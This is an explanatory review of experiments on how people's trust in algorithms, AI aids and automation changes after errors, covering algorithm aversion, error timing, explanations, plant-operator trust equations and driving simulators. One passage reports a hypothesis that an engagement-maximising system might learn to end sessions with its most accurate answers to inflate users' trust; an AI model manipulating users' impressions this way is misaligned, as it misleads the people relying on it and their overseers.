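Both reanalyses matched the published figures, but new data are scarcer. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning to repeat the experiment, lists one published replication. In it, Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated Study 3b and found an effect of similar size. Among people who had seen no forecasts, 67% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both the algorithm's forecasts and their own.

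### Whether people lose confidence in algorithms faster

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. They imagine a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late. If the detour was her own idea, she dismisses the mistake, but if her GPS suggested it, she becomes reluctant to use the GPS again.

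To test this, they asked participants to rate their confidence in the model and in the human from 1 to 5. The table compares participants who had seen a given forecaster with those who had not.

| Study | Confidence lost in the model after seeing it | Confidence lost in the human after seeing the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3a | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All four drops in confidence in the model were statistically significant, but only Study 4 showed a significant drop for the human. An analysis suggested that lower confidence in the model partly explained why fewer people chose it. That analysis is weaker than it looks because participants rated their confidence after choosing, and someone who has just bet on herself may rate the model lower to justify the bet.

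The ratings show that confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human, but people who had watched the model still overestimated its accuracy. In Study 1, the control group thought the model came within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while the group that watched the model put it at 28%. The bonuses imply a true figure of about 18%. For the human, the control group's estimate was 37% and the estimate of the group that watched the human was 27%, against a true figure of about 14%. The control group was far too optimistic about both forecasters, and watching either one brought estimates closer to the truth.

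They also had good reason to be disappointed in that study's model. If students are spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answers "50" every time will miss by about 25 on average, and the model missed by 22. Under the Beta benchmark, a high expectation based on little more than a description should fall steeply after results like these.

Study 3b gives mixed evidence on whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves, although the true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model forecast expected it to get 15 right, and people who had watched only their own forecasts expected to get 8 right. Expectations of the model fell by more states, but both fell by about half.

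Estimates of the average error fit the explanation better. In Study 3b, people who had seen both sets of forecasts overestimated the model's average miss, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it had been 4.4 during their practice. They correctly estimated their own average miss at 8.3 ranks.

They still thought that the model was closer to the truth, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Beliefs about accuracy therefore cannot fully explain this choice. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Self-confidence also mattered in Study 2. People who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easy target, were more confident in themselves but no more confident in the model, and they chose the model less often.

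People may prefer the human because they hope for a perfect forecast. Participants in Studies 3a and 3b could earn the full dollar only by being exactly right, and people might think that only humans have flashes of brilliance. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Dietvorst and Bharti suggesting that people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. But this explanation doesn't fit Study 3b, where every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right.

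Participants also believed that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect an algorithm that makes a mistake to make more, but may expect a person to learn from theirs. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) likewise attribute the avoidance of algorithmic advice to the often false assumption that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Showing people that an algorithm learns may therefore reduce this avoidance.

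However, the studies never compared reactions to "the same mistake". Dietvorst and colleagues reasonably see the contrast as more striking because the human forecasters made larger errors than the model. But participants also expected more of the model, and an error of a given size is more disappointing from a forecaster expected to be excellent. To show that people judge algorithms by a harsher standard, an experiment would need a human and an algorithm with the same expected accuracy and the same errors.

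### Experiments in which people preferred the algorithm

In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins compares these results with six experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) that seem to contradict them. In those experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture, predicting how popular songs would become and predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation". Other researchers whom they asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

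The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and neither had the control groups in the 2015 studies, most of whom also chose the algorithm. Both teams therefore found that people are often willing to use an algorithm at first. The dispute is mainly about whether to call people averse to algorithms in general. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, note that researchers have recently disputed the idea of a default reluctance, and the control groups' choices support that objection.

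A more serious challenge comes from experiments in which people relied on an AI more after seeing its results. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again, saw an AI's estimate for each and could revise their own. Half the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

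Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has given that estimate a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the estimate, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

Learning the outcomes raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Charts showing which facts the AI had relied on had a smaller, unreliable effect. Feedback also improved accuracy slightly, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

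*The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes a similar trend in six studies of corporate credit ratings. Participants made 30 ratings with advice from an AI and saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Over time, their first guesses moved closer to the AI's ratings and they relied more on its advice, though they rarely gave up their own view completely. Some of this may reflect practice rather than trust, because people who get better at rating companies will agree more often with an accurate AI.

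### Differences in design that could explain the disagreement

Feedback reduced reliance in the 2015 experiments but increased it in Ahn and colleagues' experiments. The number of forecasts people saw cannot explain the difference, since it was 10 or 15 in the 2015 experiments and 12 in Ahn and colleagues'. People in the speed-dating task could compare the AI with themselves, but this is not enough to explain the difference either, because the model-and-human groups in 2015 could do the same.

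The results probably differ partly because participants were given different kinds of choice. Participants in 2015 had to use either the model or the human for every paid forecast, while Ahn and colleagues let people adjust their forecasts part of the way towards the AI's. *Not So Averse After All*, an article on managers' forecasts, replaces the older design because that design asks participants to abandon their own forecast.

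A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is H and the model's is M, and that the errors are unrelated and lean in neither direction. To minimise the squared error of her final forecast, she should give the model a weight of

H² / (H² + M²)

If a forecaster expects to miss by 25 percentiles and the model by 20, the best weight to put on the model's forecast is 0.61. If she then watches the model and concludes that it misses by 26, the best weight falls modestly, to 0.48. But if she has to choose one forecaster, she switches from the model to herself. An all-or-nothing choice can therefore lead people to reject a model completely after a small loss of confidence. Letting them adjust the model's forecasts, which Dietvorst and colleagues later tested as a remedy, makes the choice less stark.

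This explains why the 2015 effects were large, but not why feedback raised reliance in the speed-dating task. Starting expectations could explain that. Feedback should lower reliance on a system when it does worse than people expected and raise it when the system does better. The control group in Study 1 expected the model to hit its target more than twice as often as it did. Participants in the speed-dating experiments may have expected little from an AI that predicts romance, though this is a guess.

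Mistakes were also harder to see in the speed-dating task. A model that puts a student at the 70th percentile when the student is actually at the 40th has missed by 30 points. But if an AI gives a couple a 60% chance of a second date and they don't go on one, the estimate may still have been sensible. Such feedback might reassure people that the AI's estimates are usually on the right side of 50% without showing them a clear error each time.

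The comparison groups differed as well. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the AI's estimates, and the groups differed only in whether they also saw the outcomes. In the 2015 studies, people who did not see the model's results did not see its forecasts either. Some of the loss of confidence in those studies could therefore come from the forecasts themselves, for example if a participant thought the model had badly underrated an impressive applicant.

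*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* proposes that repetition, clear feedback and money at stake together reduce aversion by teaching people how poor their own judgement is. The credit-rating studies are compatible with this idea, but the 2015 studies give reason to doubt it. In those studies, practising without the model made people less confident in their own accuracy but did not significantly increase their use of the model.

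### Reactions to a single mistake

None of the 2015 studies isolates the effect of a first error. In Study 3b the model ranked about one state in eight exactly right, so a typical participant in the model group watched it miss about nine times out of ten, by varying amounts. Participants chose only once, at the end, so their confidence could have dropped at the first miss, declined gradually or held until one very large error. No group watched a model that made no mistakes. The studies measure what happens when people learn how imperfect a forecaster is. To study a first error, researchers would have to record people's reliance after each forecast.

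Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people responded to bad advice during a forecasting task. They did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice. After receiving bad advice, however, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. This supports the claim that people forgive humans more easily than machines, but not the claim that they generally dislike machines.

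In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested how people recover, over successive forecasts, from bad advice by an otherwise good adviser. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion. However, the experiment had only 87 participants, divided between conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it weakens Prahl and Van Swol's finding only slightly.

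Reactions may also depend on what the algorithm is for. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to use one that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Fewer used one that tried to infer what they would have chosen themselves. After a round that paid nothing, people were more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated their preferences, but not the one that maximised the average. A good choice of lottery can still pay nothing, so some of the people who abandoned the algorithm were reacting to bad luck.

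Ahn and colleagues also found that when following the AI had made a participant's estimate worse, the participant gave its advice less weight for the next couple. This happened only among people who learned the outcomes, so it was probably a response to the bad result. Reliance in the same group still rose on average from one couple to the next, which means the drops after bad results were smaller than the gains after good ones. The analysis was exploratory, and because it pooled all the bad results a participant had seen, it cannot show whether the first reduced reliance more than the fourth.

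## An early or a late error in an AI decision aid

Researchers can isolate the effect of an error's timing by keeping the number of errors the same and varying when a single mistake occurs. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, with 364 people recruited online and an AI that supposedly classified images. They concluded that a severe error at the end of a task damages trust most. Several experiments that followed people during a task found instead that early errors do more damage. The results differ partly because the researchers measured trust at different times.

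### One false alarm among 14 images

Participants imagined being either military operators reporting battlefield threats or social media moderators protecting 13- to 17-year-olds from harmful posts. The instructions warned them that the AI might not be perfect. For each of 14 images, they saw the AI's classification, indicated whether they agreed, and then learned the correct answer, so anyone paying attention would notice when the AI was wrong.

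In 12 of the 16 groups, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came with the first image, the last image or a random one in between, and it was either mild or severe, based on how 117 other people had judged the possible mistakes. In the other four groups, the AI made no mistakes. After the last image, everyone rated 12 statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for both settings combined.

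| Position of the error | Mild error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Random image | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Last image | 3.30 | 2.72 |
| No error | 3.26 | 3.40 |

Overall, trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image.

A mild error barely affected trust, whether it came early or late. Noticing a first mistake therefore does not always sharply reduce trust, at least among people who expect some mistakes. Severe errors did lower trust, and some participants thought a single severe error outweighed 13 correct answers. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote.

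The bottom row shows how much these averages can vary by chance. Freel and colleagues also assigned the error-free groups to a mild or severe condition, but nobody in those groups saw an error. The two groups' averages still differ by 0.14 points, which is more than the 0.10-point difference between an early and a late error.

### Whether the late error really cost more trust

Freel and colleagues compared the 16 groups in pairs and found significant differences only in the military setting. People in that setting who saw a severe error on the last image trusted the AI 0.74 to 0.91 points less than those who saw a mild error or none. The paper lists no significant difference between them and people in the same setting who saw a severe error earlier, so the comparisons don't show that a severe error reduces trust more when it comes late.

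The best evidence on timing is the gap between 2.98 and 2.72 in the table. The gap is about twice its standard error, which would be suggestive if Freel and colleagues had made only one comparison, but they made many.

They also conclude that people forgave severe late errors more readily in the social-media setting. A severe error on the last image lowered trust by 0.55 points there, compared with 0.85 in the military setting. The 0.55-point drop was not significant (p = .34), but this p-value includes a strict correction, apparently for all 120 possible pairs of groups. Without the correction, it would be about .003. A direct test found no evidence that the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the settings (p = .58).

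Freel and colleagues also claim that severe errors at the start were especially hard to recover from in the military setting. They support this with participants' comments but list no comparison for it. The claim may still be true, because across both settings trust was clearly lower after a severe first error than after no error.

The reported statistics for severity are also inconsistent. Freel and colleagues give its effect size as 0.04, measured by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in trust that severity explains once the other factors are set aside. This measure follows from a test's F statistic and its two degrees of freedom:

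partial η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

The reported F(1, 348) = 4.28 gives an effect size of about 0.012, less than a third of the one reported. The error is probably in the F statistic. Average trust was 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones, and with roughly equal numbers of participants in each, this difference should give an F of about 14, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.04. The test may have compared only some of the groups by mistake.

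When Freel and colleagues left out the error-free groups, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = .047), and its interaction with severity was not significant (p = .08). The overall averages for early, random and late errors differ so little that the timing effect needs checking.

The feedback may have exaggerated the effect of severity. A sample in the study's appendix describes the AI's error as "a very minor misclassification". If the real feedback included similar labels, some participants were reacting to the researchers' judgment of the error as well as to the error itself.

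### What a single rating at the end can show

Participants who saw a late error rated their trust immediately afterwards, while those who saw an early error then watched the AI classify 13 images correctly before rating theirs. The study therefore did not measure the immediate drop in trust after an early error, and it gave people no time to recover from a late one. One participant who saw an early error wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool", but gave a trust rating only after this change of mind.

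A final rating is still a fair test of whether order itself matters, because by then everyone who saw an error had seen 13 correct classifications and one wrong one. The small overall difference between early and late errors fits the Beta benchmark, which ignores order.

If severe late errors do reduce trust more than early ones, one explanation is recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. Freel and colleagues favour this explanation. But participants may also have suspected that the AI was getting worse, a possibility the benchmark excludes by assuming constant accuracy. Someone whose car fails today after 13 good days has more reason to worry about tomorrow than someone whose car failed two weeks ago and has run well since. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling participants that the AI does not change, or by letting them continue after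 the late error.

Freel and colleagues cite robot experiments with conflicting results. Luebbers and colleagues found that people trusted a robot less after the experiment if it had failed at the end of a task than if it had failed earlier. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors reduced trust more when they happened at the beginning. The averages for severe errors in the image study give some support to Luebbers and colleagues' finding, but not enough to settle the disagreement.

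If people forgave early errors easily, the order of outputs would matter in practice. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could make an unreliable system seem better by ending each session with its most accurate answers, and that a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do this by itself. They recommend records that show a system's outputs and errors in their original order. They present the danger as a hypothesis because they did not test any such system.

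### Trust and reliance during the task

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each time before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

These results are compatible with those of Freel and colleagues. Suppose an early error causes a large drop in trust that fades after several correct answers, while a late error causes a smaller drop. Researchers who measure trust right after each error will find that the early one reduced it more, but those who measure it only at the end may find the opposite, because people have had time to recover from the early error but not the late one. A student experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance also found that the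 result depended on the measure. Perceived trustworthiness was higher after an early error than after a late one, but there was no difference in how closely people followed the advice.

Kahr and colleagues suggest that a system's good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of a later error. The Beta benchmark also predicts a larger drop in trust after an early error than after a late one, so this pattern is not evidence of irrationality. A significant drop after early errors and a non-significant drop after late errors do not prove that the two drops differ.

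Other studies suggest that trust is harder to recover. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, Indiana University's summary of research led by Antino Kim, describes users losing trust in a system that errs early, even if it is accurate afterwards. Pareek (2024) notes that better accuracy often does not restore trust to its earlier level, and that it can help only if users notice the improvement. In a study by Ortner, people playing rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm's advice often relied on it too little, particularly after early errors.

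Losing trust after one bad result can also reduce accuracy. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that the drop in reliance Ahn and colleagues found after bad results in the speed-dating task was associated with larger errors on the next couple. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it less usually made their estimates worse.

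*When Algorithms Err* is relevant to whether a user override softens the effect of an error. Its two experiments tested how people's reliance on a predictive algorithm changed after a substantial error. The effect depended on whether the error came early or late, except when users had more control over how they used the predictions.

If the timing of an error stops mattering when users have more control, that does not yet show that control protects reliance. Suppose that, with little control, reliance falls by 30 points after an early error and by 10 after a late one. With more control, timing would stop mattering if reliance fell by 10 points after either error, or by 20 after either, but only the first case would reduce the combined drop, from 40 points to 20. Indiana University reports that people who can adjust how much they depend on an AI are more satisfied and more willing to rely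 on it. That makes the first case more plausible, but being more willing to rely on a system in general is different from losing less reliance after an error.

### Longer periods of bad advice

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested trust more severely than a single error in 14 cases does. Their simulated AI got much worse and then recovered. With its advice, 131 participants classified 216 images. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images and the last 72. In between, its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%.

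Peters and Scharlau measured performance by d′, which measures how well people tell two categories apart, with 0 meaning guessing. Average d′ was 2.0 at the start, fell to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the period of bad advice, and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. Participants evidently kept using the advice, since they did much better at the end than in an earlier session without it. Over the whole task, they agreed with correct advice 86% of the time and with incorrect advice 45% of the time.

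Participants also rated their trust five times, but these ratings are hard to interpret. Peters and Scharlau report in their abstract that trust rose after the advice got worse, but in the main text that it fell and did not recover. Either way, the ratings did not change substantially when accuracy first dropped, from 90% to 75%. People may need to see many errors before they notice that a system has become less accurate.

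Warning participants in advance did not help. The researchers told about half of them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against incorrect advice was too small to distinguish from chance. A general warning may make people doubt good and bad advice alike because it gives them no way to tell them apart.

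*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* describes another task in which behavioural trust, meaning reliance on the model's advice, did not decline over time. Participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with help from a more accurate or a less accurate model, and they trusted the more accurate one more.

### Outputs that violate expectations

An error can lower trust only if the user suspects that something is wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether violated expectations explain this loss of trust. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw an AI's suitability score from 0 to 100% and then gave their own rating. They could override the AI's score by any amount.

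Three scores matched the average judgement of six graduate students who specialised in work psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. The accurate scores formed one block and the wrong ones another, and participants saw the two blocks in random order. After each applicant, they rated their trust in the algorithm and whether it had "returned a value that I expected". They rated its competence after each block.

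| Measure | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance of participant's rating from the score (0 to 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

The wrong scores violated people's expectations more, and people trusted the AI less and moved further from its scores. Hunsicker and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by a third variable, in this case expectation violation. Wrong scores raised expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.72 points less trust. The product, about 0.45, accounts for the entire 0.44-point loss of trust. Expectation violation also accounted for the whole effect on perceived competence.

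It accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which participants' own ratings moved further from wrong scores than from accurate ones. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. But anchoring should keep people close to wrong scores too, so it cannot explain why they moved further from them. A single question about expectations may have been too crude to measure how strongly participants disagreed with a score.

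The mediation result is also weaker causal evidence than "fully mediated" might suggest. Participants did not state their expectations beforehand. They reported their surprise and trust together after seeing the score, so someone who disliked a score could easily mark it down on both questions. Hunsicker and colleagues had planned to test perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and they acknowledge that they changed the model while writing the paper. Their results show that people lose trust when an output seems wrong to them, but not that surprise causes the loss.

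People also found accurate scores only somewhat less surprising than scores that were far too low. They moved almost 15 points away from the accurate scores, which made their ratings worse.

Expectation violation could explain why a severe error might reduce trust most when it comes late in a task. After 13 correct answers, people expect another, so a mistake surprises them more than it would have at the start. But those answers are also evidence that the system usually works, so the mistake should change their overall opinion less. Late errors will therefore reduce trust more if people react mainly to surprise, while early errors will cause the larger immediate drop if people weigh the whole record.

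Initial expectations also matter. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022), participants in a calculation task trusted an AI partner more than a human one before the task began, so an arithmetic mistake by the AI would violate a higher expectation.

### Explanations and feedback

Hunsicker and colleagues expected explanations to make wrong scores easier to spot. Half their participants saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the applicant's score. When a score was wrong, the chart contradicted the applicant's CV. One chart presented an applicant's final grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the grade was above average and the applicant spoke fluent English.

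The charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them stayed closer to wrong scores than participants who did not, and were no more surprised by those scores. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw them felt that they understood the algorithm better, but they were no better at noticing its errors.

One reason may be that the charts repeated the error. Hunsicker and colleagues had lowered the bars to match the wrong scores, so a participant who did not check the CV saw five apparent reasons to believe the score. A chart that correctly showed the applicant's strengths next to a low score might have exposed the mistake. The experiment is therefore evidence only against explanations that justify whatever the system produces.

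*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

The participants in Freel and colleagues' study learned the correct answer after every image, which users of AI systems often do not. For example, a moderator who removes a harmless post on an AI's advice may never find out that the AI was wrong, in which case the mistake does not change her trust in it.

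## Operators and drivers who can take over from automation

Experiments with plant operators and drivers let users override the automation and expose them to an error they are likely to notice. For example, a driver whose car stops by itself on the motorway can take the wheel, and unlike the moderator with the harmless post, she knows at once that something has gone wrong.

### The pasteurisation plant

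Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, reported an early experiment that followed trust in automation over time. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, whose own experiment appears below, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gently while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each fault.

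Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the equation for fighter pilots, give its coefficients:

T(t) = 0.57 × T(t − 1) − 0.74 × F(t) + 0.74 × 0.40 × F(t − 1) + 0.062 × P(t) − 0.062 × 0.21 × P(t − 1)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, from 1 to 10. The first term means that 57% of the previous trial's trust carries over.
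- F(t) is the size of the fault, coded 0 for none and 1 to 4 for faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. With a 30% fault, a pump set to 100 units delivers roughly 70 or 130.
- F(t − 1) is the fault on the previous trial. That fault still weighs on trust through the first term, and this term removes part of the weight, so trust recovers faster.
- P(t) and P(t − 1) are the plant's performance on the current and the previous trial, as a percentage of the best possible.

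The table shows how far the equation lowers trust for the largest fault, if the plant's performance stays the same.

| Trial | Fault on one trial only | Fault that persists |
|---|---|---|
| First trial with the fault | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| One trial later | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| Two trials later | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| Three trials later | −0.16 | −3.91 |
| Eventually | 0 | −4.13 |

A brief fault lowers trust by almost three points, but trust recovers five-sixths of that loss one trial later. If the fault also cuts the plant's performance by 20 percentage points, trust falls by another 1.2 points.

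The equation does not distinguish a first error from later ones. Because it goes back only one trial, a fault on trial 40 lowers trust exactly as much as the same fault on trial 26. Raeth and Reising explain that they left out earlier trials because adding them did not improve the fit. But with only two faults per participant, the data could hardly have shown a difference between a first error and a later one.

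In the equation, a rise in performance also adds as much trust as an equal fall removes. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, which lets trust respond unevenly to good and bad performance. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that nobody tested why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular variables. They add that anyone who wants to use the equation outside the plant has to redefine performance and faults.

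### When operators take over

Whether an operator switches to manual control depends on her confidence in her own skill as well as on her trust. In later work, Lee and Moray described the use of automation with a second equation, which Raeth and Reising also report. In simplified notation it is

A(t) = φ × A(t − 1) + a × [T(t) − SC(t)] + b × B + random variation

Here A is how much of the work the operator leaves to the automation, T is her trust in it, and SC is her confidence in her own manual control. B is her general bias for or against automation. The weight φ represents habit, since people tend to keep the setting they already have.

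Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in the automation from 8 to 5. One rates her own skill at 7, so her trust minus her self-confidence falls from +1 to −2, which makes her more likely to take manual control. The other rates his skill at 3, so the difference falls from +5 to +2, and he will probably leave the automation on. The same loss of trust can therefore lead to different behaviour. An operator may keep using automation he distrusts if he trusts himself even less.

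Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea on the same plant. Trust, self-confidence and individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Some of this close fit may come from habit, since any model that includes the previous setting will predict the next one well if operators rarely change it. Another experiment confirmed the pattern under different fault conditions and showed that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

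A later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, makes the role of habit explicit. An operator's preference for automatic over manual control moves only a fraction s of the way towards the latest evidence at each step:

new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × evidence + random variation

If s is 0.2, one bad trial shifts the preference by a fifth of the distance. An operator who strongly favoured automation will leave it on, while one who was nearly indifferent may turn it off.

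Operators may also be slower to return to automation than to leave it. Raeth and Reising cite Riley's observation that a pilot who can do a task manually loses little by turning the automation off, so he will turn it off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. They add that Riley's data support this.

Overriding the automation could slow the recovery of trust. Operators regained trust in the plant as they watched the pumps perform well again, and an operator who has taken over sees less of that performance. The power to intervene may therefore make a failure less frightening but prolong its effect on reliance. It is unclear from the equations which effect is stronger, because every operator in these experiments could take over.

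### The first failure after a long faultless run

Many users expect automation to be nearly perfect. Researchers call this expectation the "perfect automation schema" and often trace it to *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with participants from Cameron University. A user with this expectation can lose a lot of trust after one error. A large drop is reasonable by the Beta benchmark if she had merely assumed that machines don't make mistakes.

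A long record of success also makes the first failure harder to notice. In a 1996 experiment that also simulated the control of an industrial process, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee found that operators looked more often at automation they distrusted. Trust normally rises while a system works without errors, so operators probably check it least just before the first failure.

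The delay in noticing a fault can grow quickly as operators check less often. Suppose an operator looks at a pump in a random share m of all minutes and spots a fault whenever she looks. On average, she will notice a new fault after 1/m minutes. That is 2 minutes if she checks in half of all minutes, and 20 if she checks in one out of twenty. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* are an extreme example of noticing a fault late.

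An operator may detect a fault late without having trusted the system too much. Checking takes attention away from other work, and a system with a long faultless record needs fewer checks than a new one. Whether the operator checked too rarely depends on how much damage a missed fault would do, which makes it easier to judge for the crew of a ship near land than for someone pumping orange juice in a simulation.

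Results conflict on how far trust falls once people notice the first failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a system through 20 successes and one or two failures. They rated their trust five times, and it fell sharply after the failures. According to Raeth and Reising, however, Riley found in 1994 that people lost no trust at the first failure, and that danger affected their trust only after the second. People may excuse a single failure as a fluke until it happens again. Riley's result suggests that trust doesn't always drop sharply after a first failure, but it is weak evidence without more detail on how obvious and how serious the failures in his study were.

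Timing also limits how far these findings apply to vehicles. Raeth and Reising applied the plant equation to an imaginary combat flight divided into 12-second steps, and they report Lee's objection that he had derived the equation from six-minute intervals. Their curves for experienced and inexperienced pilots are predictions from the model and don't use data from real pilots. Drivers also have to decide within seconds whether to take over, so researchers need to measure their trust separately.

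### Malfunctions and takeover requests in a simulated car

*The more you know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) reports two simulator studies at Ulm University that measured drivers' trust repeatedly. The simulated car could drive itself on a motorway and overtake other vehicles. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove, but remained responsible for supervising it. The researchers told them they could take over at any time.

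In the first study, 31 people rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Shortly before the fourth rating, about half of them experienced a malfunction. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and these participants then drove manually for a short time. The second study had 47 participants and also tested whether information about malfunctions reduced their effect.

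| Group | Just before | Right after | Next rating | End of the automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Study 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Study 2, malfunction, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Study 2, malfunction, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Study 2, no malfunction, not informed | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
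| Study 2, no malfunction, informed | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

An unexplained malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and trust had almost fully recovered by the next rating. This is a small loss for an event that left the driver stopped beside a motorway. Part of the reason must be that the car handled the failure safely without the driver's help, and that nobody was at risk in a simulator.

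The recovery is less certain than the table suggests. Neither study found a significant difference in final trust between people who had experienced a malfunction and comparable people who had not. But the second study compared only 11 people with 13, and its result is compatible with a lasting loss of almost a full point. Kraus and colleagues also used a seven-item questionnaire right after the malfunction and a five-item version for the measurements just before and after that one, so small changes could come from the different questions. Comparing the groups largely removes this problem, because the groups without a malfunction answered the same questionnaires.

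All the drivers in the first study had already seen the car stop by itself during a practice drive, without being told why, so the later malfunction was not their first error. Only the uninformed participants in the second study experienced their first malfunction during the main drive. Their trust fell by 0.47 points, compared with 0.63 in the first study. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in other ways, but it gives no sign that the first malfunction reduced trust more than the second.

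The first study also included takeover requests, in which the car reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take control. Although the system was working as designed, trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request, then returned to 5.52. Trust fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the final rating. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because that rating came soon afterwards and used the longer questionnaire.

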